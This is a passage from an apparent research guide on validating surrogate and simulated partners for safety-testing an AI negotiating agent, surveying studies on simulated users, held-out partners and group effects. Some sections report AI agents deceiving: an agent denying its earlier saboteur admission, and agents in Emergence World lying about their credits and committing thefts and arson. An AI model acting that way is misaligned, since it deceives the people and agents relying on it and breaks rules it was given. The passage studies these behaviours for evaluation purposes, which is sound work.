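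The next check is whether the surrogates can predict unseen situations. The researchers left out whole situations, including all their repeated measurements, so that a surrogate couldn't do well by remembering them. All three surrogates met the criteria set in advance and would have looked ready to use if testing had stopped there.

The third check is whether the training data covers the situations that a live group produces. For each situation, the researchers found the 16 most similar ones in the training data. They checked whether any were close enough and whether the language model had responded to them consistently. Only the surrogate for the numerical summary had adequate coverage. For the histogram with midpoints, none of the 36 situations resembling those in live groups had enough support. For the histogram with endpoints, 5.3 percent of 1,430 such situations had enough.

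The problem with the endpoint histogram was that in 64 percent of cases, the model's responses to the most similar situations disagreed too much to support a prediction, even though every situation had an exact match in the training data. The surrogate may have lacked some information that affected the model's choice, or the measurements may have been too noisy. A surrogate seller that tracks only the price and the round number would have the same problem if the real seller also responds to the buyer's tone.

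The last check is accuracy on new live runs, and only the surrogate for the numerical summary reached it. Before this check, the researchers found that the surrogate gave the language model a 4 to 24 percent chance of staying in some situations from live groups where the model always moved. The surrogate correctly predicted staying when the other agents were evenly balanced on opposite sides, but it applied that pattern too widely. The researchers added a rule to separate the two cases, then compared the revised surrogate, without further changes, with 44 new live runs. Its average error fell by 0.057 for the share of agents moving and by 0.013 for the group's final alignment, which runs from 0 to 1. The revision did not improve every outcome measured.

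These checks cost money, since the 44 live runs took 55,600 model calls, about as many as 33 full runs with 17 agents. *Staged Semantic Distillation* likewise reports that the first run with its small model was no cheaper than using the original agent, because training it required recording 203,100 calls. A fitted surrogate therefore makes sense only if the company plans to use it many times.

### Why the stand-in must read the same text

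In their main experiment, Ezaki and colleagues ran groups of GPT-5.4 mini agents and groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents from the same starting positions, without surrogates. They varied only how far a chosen action moved an agent and the text describing the situation. The table shows how many of six runs ended with the agents closely aligned.

| Text the agents read | GPT, short moves | GPT, long moves | Claude, short moves | Claude, long moves |
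|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical summary | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Histogram with midpoints | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Histogram with endpoints | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Summaries brought agents together and histograms kept them apart in GPT groups, but the opposite was true for Claude. A tester who had studied only GPT groups might have assumed that their pattern applied to agents in general.

The summary omits some of the detail in the histograms, so this comparison changes both the information and its presentation. To separate the two effects, the researchers showed GPT the same 48 situations in different formats. The two histograms contain identical shares, but switching between them changed the action probabilities by an average total variation distance of 0.290, about three times the difference between repeated batches. Putting the six summary numbers in a table changed the probabilities by 0.145 on average,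 but had no measurable effect in more than half of the situations. Adding irrelevant text changed them by 0.414. The researchers did not test the table or the added text in live groups, so it is still unknown whether presentation alone can determine if a group aligns.

These agents had no goal and only three possible actions, and an agent with a clear task may be less sensitive to wording. Even so, a stand-in should read the same text as the agent it replaces. If the vendor's software shows the real seller a stock table and a summary of past orders before each message, a prompted emulation should get them in the same format. A fitted surrogate reads no text, but it imitates an agent that was responding to specific text. If the vendor redesigns that text, the surrogate may become inaccurate, even if the seller's model stays the same.

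The buying agent can be affected in the same way. A fitted surrogate might output only a price, such as 870, which the test software then puts into a standard sentence, whereas the real seller would have written a paragraph. The buying agent could then behave differently because of the sentence rather than the price.

### When better predictions give worse results

Testers usually choose the surrogate that best predicts single decisions. Guan, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* that this can lead to a poor choice. Their simulation, Light Society, models how opinions spread when influential agents talk to their neighbours. A small neural network trained on a language model's answers determines whether each listener changes its opinion.

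The researchers saved the network at ten points during training. On the question of whether humans will build a city on Mars within 50 years, the version with the highest accuracy score, 0.843 out of 1, had an error of 7.14 percentage points in the share of conversations that changed someone's opinion. A later version scored 0.835, but its error was only 2.48 points. On another question, five types of surrogate had accuracy scores between 0.75 and 0.77, but their errors in that share ranged from 8.6 to 19.4 points.

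Suppose a language model changes its opinion 30 percent of the time in situations that look alike to its surrogate. A surrogate that always predicts no change is right 70 percent of the time, but it never changes its opinion. One that changes at random with probability 0.3 is right only 58 percent of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), but it changes as often as the original. A stand-in for the selling agent should therefore draw its actions from the predicted probabilities, because if it always takes the most likely action, it will never make the rare threat that causes a leak.

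Guan and colleagues recommend shortlisting surrogates by their accuracy on single decisions, then picking the one whose overall mix of decisions is closest to the language model's. A surrogate can match that mix and still make its choices at the wrong moments, so this method still doesn't test a running group.

Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested groups of interacting agents using 9,455 published runs in which 32 agents discussed a statement over eight rounds and stated whether they agreed with it. Itkin fitted simple formulas that predicted each agent's next opinion, ran them forward from the real starting opinions, and compared the group's predicted average opinion with the recorded one.

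Formulas that included the opinions of an agent's neighbours predicted individuals better in all 16 combinations of model, type of question and test condition. They also had a smaller group error in 14 of the 16, but the improvement was statistically clear in only six. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved individual predictions in 15 combinations but did not clearly improve group predictions overall.

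In one combination, Llama agents answering subjective questions, adding neighbours' opinions reduced the error in individual predictions (measured by log loss) from 0.183 to 0.145 but raised the error in the group's average opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, from 0.421 to 0.531. A formula that ignored the other agents had the highest individual error of the three, 0.224, but the lowest group error, 0.171. Itkin chose this case because it shows a clear reversal, so it isn't typical of the 16 combinations.

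Findings about which surrogate works best may also not hold for new topics. In earlier experiments, adding past opinions made group forecasts worse for Gemma agents and better for Qwen agents. Itkin then held the formulas fixed and ran 192 new discussions on 24 other statements. For forecasts that started from the initial opinions, the new runs did not confirm either effect.

When the formulas could use the first three real rounds, past opinions did help forecast the next three for Qwen. But a much simpler model had a squared error of only 0.0135, compared with 0.144 for the neighbour-based formula adjusted to the same three rounds. The simpler model used just two numbers, the chance that an agent who agrees will agree next time and the chance that an agent who disagrees will switch to agreeing. A surrogate that outperforms several versions of itself may therefore still do worse than a trivial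 model. Forecasts that begin after three real rounds are also weak evidence about a safety test in which the stand-in has to play the seller from the first message.

### How the error changes with the size of the group

In a test with hundreds of agents, errors by individual stand-ins may cancel out. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* proposes that testers can use what each agent sees to predict whether the errors will cancel out. The paper's method fits a simple formula to a few hundred or a few thousand of a language model's decisions and treats the whole population as copies of an average agent.

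If all the agents respond to the same signal, such as a published market price, the remaining error is chance variation. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of agents, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the error. If each community sees its own signal, the errors within a community all go in the same direction, so the total error stops shrinking unless more communities are added. If agents respond only to their neighbours, the error depends on the network and may even grow with the group.

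Averaging can also fail when each agent misreads the signal independently. Suppose the buying agent leaks its limit once a seller has asked for it four times. If half the sellers ask twice and half ask six times, half the negotiations end in a leak. A stand-in for the average seller asks four times and causes a leak every time. More generally, if $A(g)$ is the average response to a signal $g$, and agents misread the signal with variance $\sigma^2$, using the average signal causes an error of about

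$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|A''(g)|\,\sigma^2,$$

where $A''$ measures how curved the response is. This part of the error doesn't shrink as the group grows. If $m$ is the average error for one agent and $v$ is the variance, larger groups stop helping at around $N^* = v/m^2$ agents.

Itkin tested this with decisions by DeepSeek, which played a household choosing whether to work and how much to spend. All five predictions made in advance held for spending, where the response was nearly a straight line, but two of the five failed for work, where the response was strongly curved. The error stayed at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents, although Itkin had expected it to keep falling. The formula for curved responses, applied afterwards, gave the same 0.018 and put $N^*$ at about 29 agents. In a later test, the three core predictions held for 12 of 13 sets of decisions from five developers' models.

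This is good evidence for the mathematics of averaging, but the simulated populations ran on formulas fitted to the models' answers, not on live agents. Itkin's later study included live groups of 16 to 128 agents and found no consistent fall in error as groups grew. Those runs lasted only three rounds and their surrogates tracked every agent separately, so they don't refute the earlier prediction, but they suggest that testers should measure the effect of group size themselves. Averaging across agents can't reduce error in a test with only one buyer and one seller.

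### Replacing agents gradually

Testers with access to the real agents can replace them with stand-ins a few at a time and see when the outcome changes. Guan and colleagues did this in a network of 10,000 agents, with stand-ins making 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the decisions. The curves of opinion over time kept the same general shape and turned at nearly the same points. This is encouraging, but a safety test also needs a numerical limit on how much the outcome may change.

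Suppose the company wants to test its buying agent in a market with 20 selling agents. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the outcome and the largest acceptable change before seeing any results, for instance \$5 in the average price.
2. Run the market several times with all the real sellers, to see how much the outcome varies by chance.
3. Replace 5, 10, 15 and finally all 20 sellers, choosing them at random and keeping the same starting conditions. The buying agent always stays in place, because it is the agent under test.
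4. Repeat the replacements with a trivial stand-in, such as one that sends random messages from old negotiations.
5. If the outcome moves too far, find the situations in which the stand-in acts differently from the real sellers, collect more of their responses there, and refit it. Then test the new version on fresh runs.

Testing the trivial stand-in shows whether the chosen outcome can reveal a bad replacement. EconAgent, a simulated economy with language models as households, reproduces a known link between unemployment and output, with a published correlation of −0.918. Itkin found that households that tossed a coin to decide whether to work produced a stronger correlation, −0.998, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working. Matching that correlation is therefore no evidence that a stand-in behaves like the original households.

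Suppose the average price is \$820 with all real sellers, stays within \$3 of that with up to ten stand-ins, and falls to \$790 when stand-ins replace all 20 sellers. The company could then use ten stand-ins for routine price tests, but not 20. The real sellers may have been holding the price up until too few were left. A good result with half the sellers replaced therefore doesn't justify replacing all of them. Testing only with every seller replaced isn't enough either, since a good result could come from errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

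When a harm like leaks is rare, detecting a small change in its rate would take too many negotiations, so this procedure also needs a more frequent outcome, such as how often sellers ask about the budget. The company should track both, because a stand-in can ask the right number of questions but phrase them in a way that causes fewer leaks.

With a single seller, the company can replace messages instead of agents. It could have the stand-in write a quarter of the seller's messages, then half, and so on, or have the stand-in take over after a certain message. This works only if the real seller can continue a conversation in which the stand-in wrote some of the seller's messages. A vendor's live agent may not support that, especially if it keeps its own record of the negotiation.

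A company with no access to the vendor's seller agent can still use gradual replacement to check a cheap surrogate against a more expensive prompted emulation of that agent. If the leak rate stays the same as the surrogate takes over, the company can run the surrogate thousands of times instead of the emulation. It would still have to find out separately how closely the emulation matches the vendor's agent.

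## What comparisons with real people show about simulated partners

A company without access to the vendor's agent can't check its stand-in directly, but it can learn from research on simulated users, which are language models told to play the customer. Developers often use them to test chatbots and customer-service agents. Researchers have compared simulated users with real people many times, more often than they have checked any other kind of stand-in, because people can take part in experiments.

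### The same tasks with people and with simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. For example, a customer wants to return an air purifier or change a flight, and the agent has to look up the order, follow the company's rules and make the change. The agent always ran on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people did every task, which also showed how much one group of people differs from another.

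The simulators were politer and wordier than the people. GPT-4o used phrases like "please" or "thanks" in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people. About 29 percent of the people's messages had three words or fewer, but only 1 percent of GPT-4o's did. Simulators also volunteered more information and pushed back less. When something went wrong, people wrote things like "This is ridiculous", while simulators tended to suggest another approach. In the air purifier task, GPT-4o finished in three turns and a person took eight.

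To score each habit, the researchers compared the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

This calculation gives GPT-4o's politeness a score of about 48 out of 100. The User-Sim Index averages the behaviour scores with scores for how well the simulator matched people's success rates and their ratings of the agent. DeepSeek-V3.1, the closest simulator, scored 76.0 on this index, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

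The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with real people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8 percent, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated the agent.

The simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 scored its human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. In the laptop test, the company shouldn't ask the stand-in seller whether the buying agent behaved well. It can instead have a program search the messages for the $900 limit and a person read a sample for less direct leaks.

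The people in this study were playing a role, so they had no real purchase to be upset about. The researchers also used GPT-5 to remove poor-quality conversations. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 15, including 6 that a researcher had accepted. The filter may have removed some untidy but genuine human behaviour, in which case the true gap is larger.

### How the simulator changes the measured success rate

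Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three runs per simulator, chance could explain some of the 9-point range, but probably not all of it. Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the tasks in training.

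The researchers then chose 18 tasks for a comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In five simulated runs of each task, the agent had succeeded between zero and five times, which gave six levels of difficulty with three tasks each. If $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ and $s_i^{\text{human}}$ are the success rates at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level, the calibration error is

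$$\sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|.$$

At the hardest level, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with Americans. At the fourth level, the rates were 60 percent with simulated users and 39.0 percent with Americans. Over all six levels, the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The overall success rates were much closer, at 50 percent with simulated users and 45.2 percent with Americans, because overestimates at some levels cancelled out underestimates at others.

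Part of that error probably comes from the method. If the agent solves a task 20 percent of the time, it will fail all five simulated runs about a third of the time, and the task will be placed in the hardest level by chance. Even a perfect simulator would therefore seem to underestimate the agent at that level. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all their simulators. With this averaging, the error between groups of people was 8.1 points, and the simulators' errors ranged from 8.1 to 33.9 points.

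Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the simulator with the lowest error, matched people's success rates as well as another group of people would have, but scored only 26 out of 100 for communication style. GPT-5.1 behaved much more like people overall, but its calibration error was 17.2 points. Evidently, a stand-in that behaves more like people doesn't always reproduce their success rates more accurately.

A single calibration figure can also hide differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues found an error of 11.7 points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Likewise, an emulation that is accurate for one vendor's agent may be much less accurate for another's.

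Better instructions did not reliably close these gaps. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. Its politeness rate fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on those tasks. But the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the 6 percent for people, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to limit its politeness, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

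### Matching an average and matching a distribution

A stand-in can match people's average behavior exactly and still behave very differently from them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 people from an earlier experiment with seven language models, using 60 records of play for each model. Both groups played a game in which two companies race to develop AI, and each company chooses safe or unsafe development every round. Unsafe development is faster and earns more immediately, but it raises the chance that the winner loses everything.

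Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The other models ranged from 17 to 83 percent. People's individual rates covered almost the whole range from always safe to always unsafe, while most models stayed within a narrow band.

The researchers also sorted the people into four types of player and assigned each model's games to the closest type. The last column below gives the total variation distance between each model's shares of the four types and the human shares.

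| Player | Cautious starter | Aggressive starter | Catch-up player | Persister | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 50% | 6% | 6% | – |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52% | 33% | 3% | 12% | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2% | 78% | 20% | 0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-nano | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.60 |

The four types overlap, so these shares are rough, but GPT-5.4-nano also differed from people in other ways. A separate analysis looked for common sequences of play, and 52 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them, the highest share of any group. The opponent's last move best predicted a person's next choice, while GPT-5.4-nano's choices had no strong predictor.

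That difference would matter in a closed loop. A player who copies the opponent's last move and one who tosses a coin may both choose unsafe development half the time. If the tested agent always played safe, the first player would soon do the same, while the second would still choose unsafe development half the time.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because it sets 340 different people against repeated runs of one model with one prompt. Still, many tests of simulated users also use a single model to stand in for a whole population.

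Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, developed a way to measure what such a model leaves out. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, and a program grouped the descriptions into 500 kinds of behaviour. If $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the shares of real and simulated users in group $c$, then

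$$\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

is large when simulators rarely do something that real users often do. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a measure of behaviour that the simulator has invented.

On a combined measure where 0 means identical, two sets of real users discussing code differed by 0.028. The closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. For writing, the closest simulator differed by 0.411. A mix of two simulators with complementary habits was closer to real users than either simulator alone.

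### Simulators trained on human behaviour

Training can change a simulated user's habits when prompting does not. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a model simulating a person searching for information averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Prompting the model with instructions to be brief and examples of real messages changed the averages, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Changing the model's parameters through training closed the gap.

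Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. They tested it on conversations from people who were not in the training data and on a second collection of conversations. Its opening messages were about as varied as real ones, and it was far better than GPT-4o at recognising when a user would end the conversation.

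GPT-4o scored 57.4 percent as an assistant on coding and maths problems when UserLM-8b played the user, compared with 74.6 percent when another GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but they didn't have people do the same tasks.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues had people do the τ-bench tasks, and UserLM-8b matched their behavior poorly. It gave nearly twice as many details, such as order numbers, per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. The tested agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people. The researchers attribute this to UserLM-8b's trouble following complicated instructions, so a lower success rate does not necessarily mean that a stand-in is more realistic.

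In a more successful example, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial players to replace people in tests of teamwork in the card game Hanabi. They first trained clones on more than 147,000 games from a website for Hanabi players. The clones predicted human moves well but often failed in unfamiliar situations. Playing with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11 to 18 percent of two-player games and 66 to 76 percent of three-player games. No human team in the researchers' published sample of games scored below 13 out of 25.

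The researchers then let the clones improve through practice, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. Training minimised

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{score}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}\right),$$

where the first term falls as the player scores more points, and the second grows as its choices depart from the original clone's. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance. After this training, fewer than 0.4 percent of games ended with a score of zero.

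Three checks suggested that the improved players, or human proxies, still played like people. They worked well with the original clones. The two-player proxies predicted 63 percent of human moves in games kept out of training, only 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones. They also gave hints on 45 and 48 percent of the turns when they could, close to the 47 percent for people.

This is good evidence of a human style of play, but none of the checks involved a live game with a person. Dizdarević and colleagues say such games would be the ultimate validation. The recorded players also followed one family of conventions, so the proxies represent that community and not Hanabi players in general.

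A company with recordings of a selling agent could use the same method to stop its clone from writing nonsense in unfamiliar negotiations. It would have to choose the clone's training goal carefully, because training for the highest profit could remove mistakes that the real seller makes or add tactics that the real seller never uses.

### Whether the checks notice a bad simulator

A high score for resemblance is useful only if a bad simulator would have scored lower. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by giving simulated users ten deliberate faults and then applying four existing sets of checks. The faults included pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work and favouring one agent. Three of the sets each caught five or six faults, and the fourth, the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index, caught none. All four missed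 the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

The team's own set of checks caught all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than the failures of the other sets because the same people chose the faults and designed the checks. Some of the set's statistics also failed to reveal a fault that cut the simulator's conversations short. The unaltered simulator talked for longer than real users, so the fault made those statistics look more human.

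Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on apps, games and other projects. The simulator that best matched real users' overall patterns of behaviour was worse than another at ranking nine agents. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the one based on real users' reactions, compared with 0.67 for the other simulator's ranking.

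The laptop company can test its own checks the same way. It could tell a copy of its stand-in never to announce a deadline, then see whether the resemblance score falls. If the score doesn't fall, a high score isn't evidence that the stand-in uses deadlines the way the real seller does.

### What carries over to AI counterparts

A simulated partner's behavior depends on which model simulates it. This finding is the most likely to apply to AI counterparts too, since personas taken from AI agents also behaved differently on different base models. The company could run the selling agent's profile on several models and treat the spread in leak rates as a minimum for its uncertainty. The uncertainty may be larger, because all the models could share an error, such as being too accommodating.

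How much a stand-in's excess cooperativeness distorts a test depends on the agent it replaces. In one test by Naous and colleagues, a simulated user asked a quiz question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in 61 percent of cases, while UserLM-8b did so in 6 percent. A stand-in seller could also start helping the buyer. But the vendor's agent it replaces probably also runs on a model trained as an assistant, so it may be just as accommodating. The error will be larger if the vendor has trained its agent to bargain hard.

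Low variety is a smaller problem when the counterpart is a single agent. That agent may vary little in its behavior, as most models did in the race game, and one well-chosen stand-in could then match it. If the buying agent will meet sellers from many developers, a single stand-in will probably be too uniform, as it is when it represents a population of people.

The biggest difference from people is that an AI counterpart can repeat a conversation without remembering it. A person who has done a task once knows how it went, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues had only three conversations per task, each with a different person. If the vendor allows it, the company could return the real selling agent to the same point in a negotiation 300 times. If the agent announces a deadline in 30 of those runs, the probability that it does so at that point is about 10 percent, give or take 3.4 points. The company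 could compare this figure with the stand-in's, then use full runs with the real seller to correct the leak rate statistically.

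## Testing against many partners instead of one

A company that can't run the real selling agent can test its buying agent with many different sellers instead of relying on a single imitation. If it can run 300 negotiations, it could hold all of them with its best stand-in, or 15 with each of 20 sellers.

To compare these plans, let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the leak rate from one seller to another, and $\sigma^2$ the variance that chance adds to a single negotiation. If the company picks $K$ sellers at random from the kinds it may meet and runs $n$ negotiations with each, the variance of its average leak rate is

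$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}.$$

With an average leak rate of 4 percent and a $\tau$ of 3 percentage points, 300 negotiations with one seller give a typical error of about 3.2 points. Spreading them over 20 sellers reduces it to about 1.3 points. The second term is the same in both plans because both use 300 negotiations, so the whole improvement comes from sampling more sellers.

This is the error in the average over all sellers. The leak rate with any one vendor's agent will still typically differ from that average by about 3 points, however many sellers the company tests. A company that will deal with only one vendor therefore also needs to know how much the leak rate varies between vendors and how high the worst one is.

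### Choosing partners and keeping some back

The sellers should differ in ways that could affect leaking, such as their base model, bargaining skill and tactics. The company could combine five tactics with models from four developers. Twenty personas on one model would be a poor choice, because a model given different profiles still writes in much the same way.

It can look for tactics in its own past negotiations and in reports of how agents behave elsewhere. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents running on various models share a group chat. In a game there, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted to being a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the logs, but the others still began to doubt the evidence. The Village isn't a controlled experiment, but the incident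 suggests adding a seller that insists the buyer has already disclosed its limit and asks it to confirm the figure.

The company should also keep some sellers out of development. If its engineers adjust the buying agent until it stops leaking to all 20, they learn little about whether it would leak to a new one. It is better to hold back one whole tactic and one whole model, which leaves 12 sellers for development and 8 for the final test. Choosing the held-out sellers at random doesn't help much, because most of them will share a model or a tactic with sellers the engineers have already used. If the engineers then change the agent because of a result with a held-out seller, they need a new held-out seller.

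### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

Researchers at DeepMind built a similar separation into Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for agents that learn by trial and error. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) defined a test scenario as a physical environment plus a "background population" of other agents. Developers could train their agents in the environment as much as they liked, but the agents met the background population only during testing.

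*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) has more than 50 environments and 250 scenarios, and distinguishes two ways of mixing the tested agents with unfamiliar ones. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, and the test is usually whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, the unfamiliar agents are the majority, and the test is often whether the tested agents can learn their customs. A company could do the same in a simulated market, with its own agents as 18 of the 20 traders in some runs and 2 in others.

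Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the tested agents. One of its secondary measures, the change in the background agents' rewards when the tested agents arrive, is more useful for a safety test. A buying agent that gets low prices by inventing rival offers would do well on the main score, but the sellers' lower rewards would show the harm.

Unfamiliar partners alone didn't stop developers from exploiting the test. In a later Melting Pot contest, 23 teams submitted agents for 51 held-out scenarios. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond the high score*, 2025) note that the winner used hand-written rules for particular environments, which all the teams could access. Their statistical analysis also suggests that the top entries did especially well in scenarios that required no cooperation. In the laptop example, this means holding back some scenarios as well as some sellers, so that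 engineers can't tune the agent to one order size or one set of delivery terms.

The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same method to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation, including haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams designed only the software around it. During development, they could submit an agent once a day and see its score with known partners. The final evaluation changed the partners, the time and place of the story, and the number of players.

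The agents scored an average of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development, which may be a sign of overfitting. But the evaluation also included some uncooperative partners, so the partners' unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

The contest also showed how much a ranking can depend on the partners. After the main evaluation, the five best entries and the baseline agent played one another in a final round. Smith and colleagues rated the agents with Elo, a chess rating system that estimates strength from results. An entry called Megamind came first in the main evaluation with 1588 points but last in the final round with 1433. The fourth-placed entry in the main evaluation, with 1564, won the final round with 1561.

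Megamind's early lead of 24 points was small, equivalent to winning about 53 percent of the time in a two-player contest. Three other ranking methods put it fourth in the final round, so its last place is uncertain, but the top three were the same under every method and didn't include Megamind. Likewise, a company that chose a buying agent by its results with one set of sellers could choose the wrong one for another set.

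### The same model in different company

Each of these tests has a fixed task and ends fairly soon. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) let groups of ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade, write, vote on laws and use more than 120 tools, including tools for punching, stealing and arson. The rules prohibited these acts, but the software allowed them. Each agent needed credits to recharge its energy and died if its energy ran out. The others could also vote to remove it.

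A single model ran all ten agents in each of four worlds. The fifth world had two agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok 4.1 Fast and three on Gemini 3 Flash. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in all five. The table shows how many of the ten agents survived in each single-model world, and what share of each model's actions were thefts, assaults or arson.

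| Model | Survivors in its own world | Violations in its own world | Violations in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The Grok agents fought, set fires and were all dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but never cast a vote, so they must have died by running out of energy. Three agents survived in the mixed world. If each agent had fared as its model did in its own world, five would have survived, the two Claude agents and the three Gemini agents.

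Grok's behaviour changed the most. Its violation rate was about ten times lower in the mixed group than among its own copies, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to the influence of the better-behaved agents around it. They conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population it is in. If so, a tester who saw Grok only with its own copies would greatly overestimate how often it breaks the rules in a mixed group like this one.

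The difference could also come from the roles Grok played. In the mixed world, it played only three of the ten roles: a scientist, a designer of new tools and an intelligence specialist. In its own world, it also played the conflict mediator, whose instructions recommended "physical confrontations". A fairer comparison would include only the three roles Grok played in both worlds.

Agents running the same model also differed a lot. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 violations, and the third committed 3. With so few agents per model, one or two can determine a model's violation rate.

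The count of crimes also missed a form of harm. Some agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when records showed they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such lies in the Claude world, more than in any other, even though it had no recorded crimes. In the mixed world they confirmed 12 deceptions of various kinds, none by Claude agents. At the Claude world's rate, the two Claude agents there would have told three or four such lies. The presence of other models may have changed their behavior here too, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

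Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times but present one representative run per world. They say that the overall pattern was consistent but the numbers varied. They also used cheaper models, not each developer's best, and don't claim to rank them. All the researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the platform, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Ten agents can be divided among four models in 286 ways, and the study tried five. Its results are good evidence that a model's behavior can depend on which other models are present, but they don't show how any of these models would behave in a different mixture.

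### How group size changes the outcome

Even when every agent runs on the same model, the number of agents can change what they do. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent games, and nobody tells the agents to agree as a group. Nearly all groups still eventually settled on one word.

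Some groups settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. A single Llama 3.1 agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Smaller groups didn't show this reversal, so a tester who ran two or four copies would have predicted the wrong outcome for a group of ten.

Luck explains part of this effect. In a small group, a word that gains an early lead by chance quickly takes over, and the word agents initially prefer is more likely to get that lead. In a large group, chance matters less, and the result depends more on how agents respond to a mixed record of past games, which can favour a different word from the one they pick with no record. A large enough group reached the same result every time, but the size required ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

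Flint and colleagues couldn't run thousands of language models at once, so they recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory. They then simulated large groups of stand-in agents that drew from those probabilities. The simulations closely matched direct runs with the models. This is a favourable case for stand-ins, because two words and a short memory leave few enough situations to record them all. A selling agent that writes free text could never be recorded so completely.

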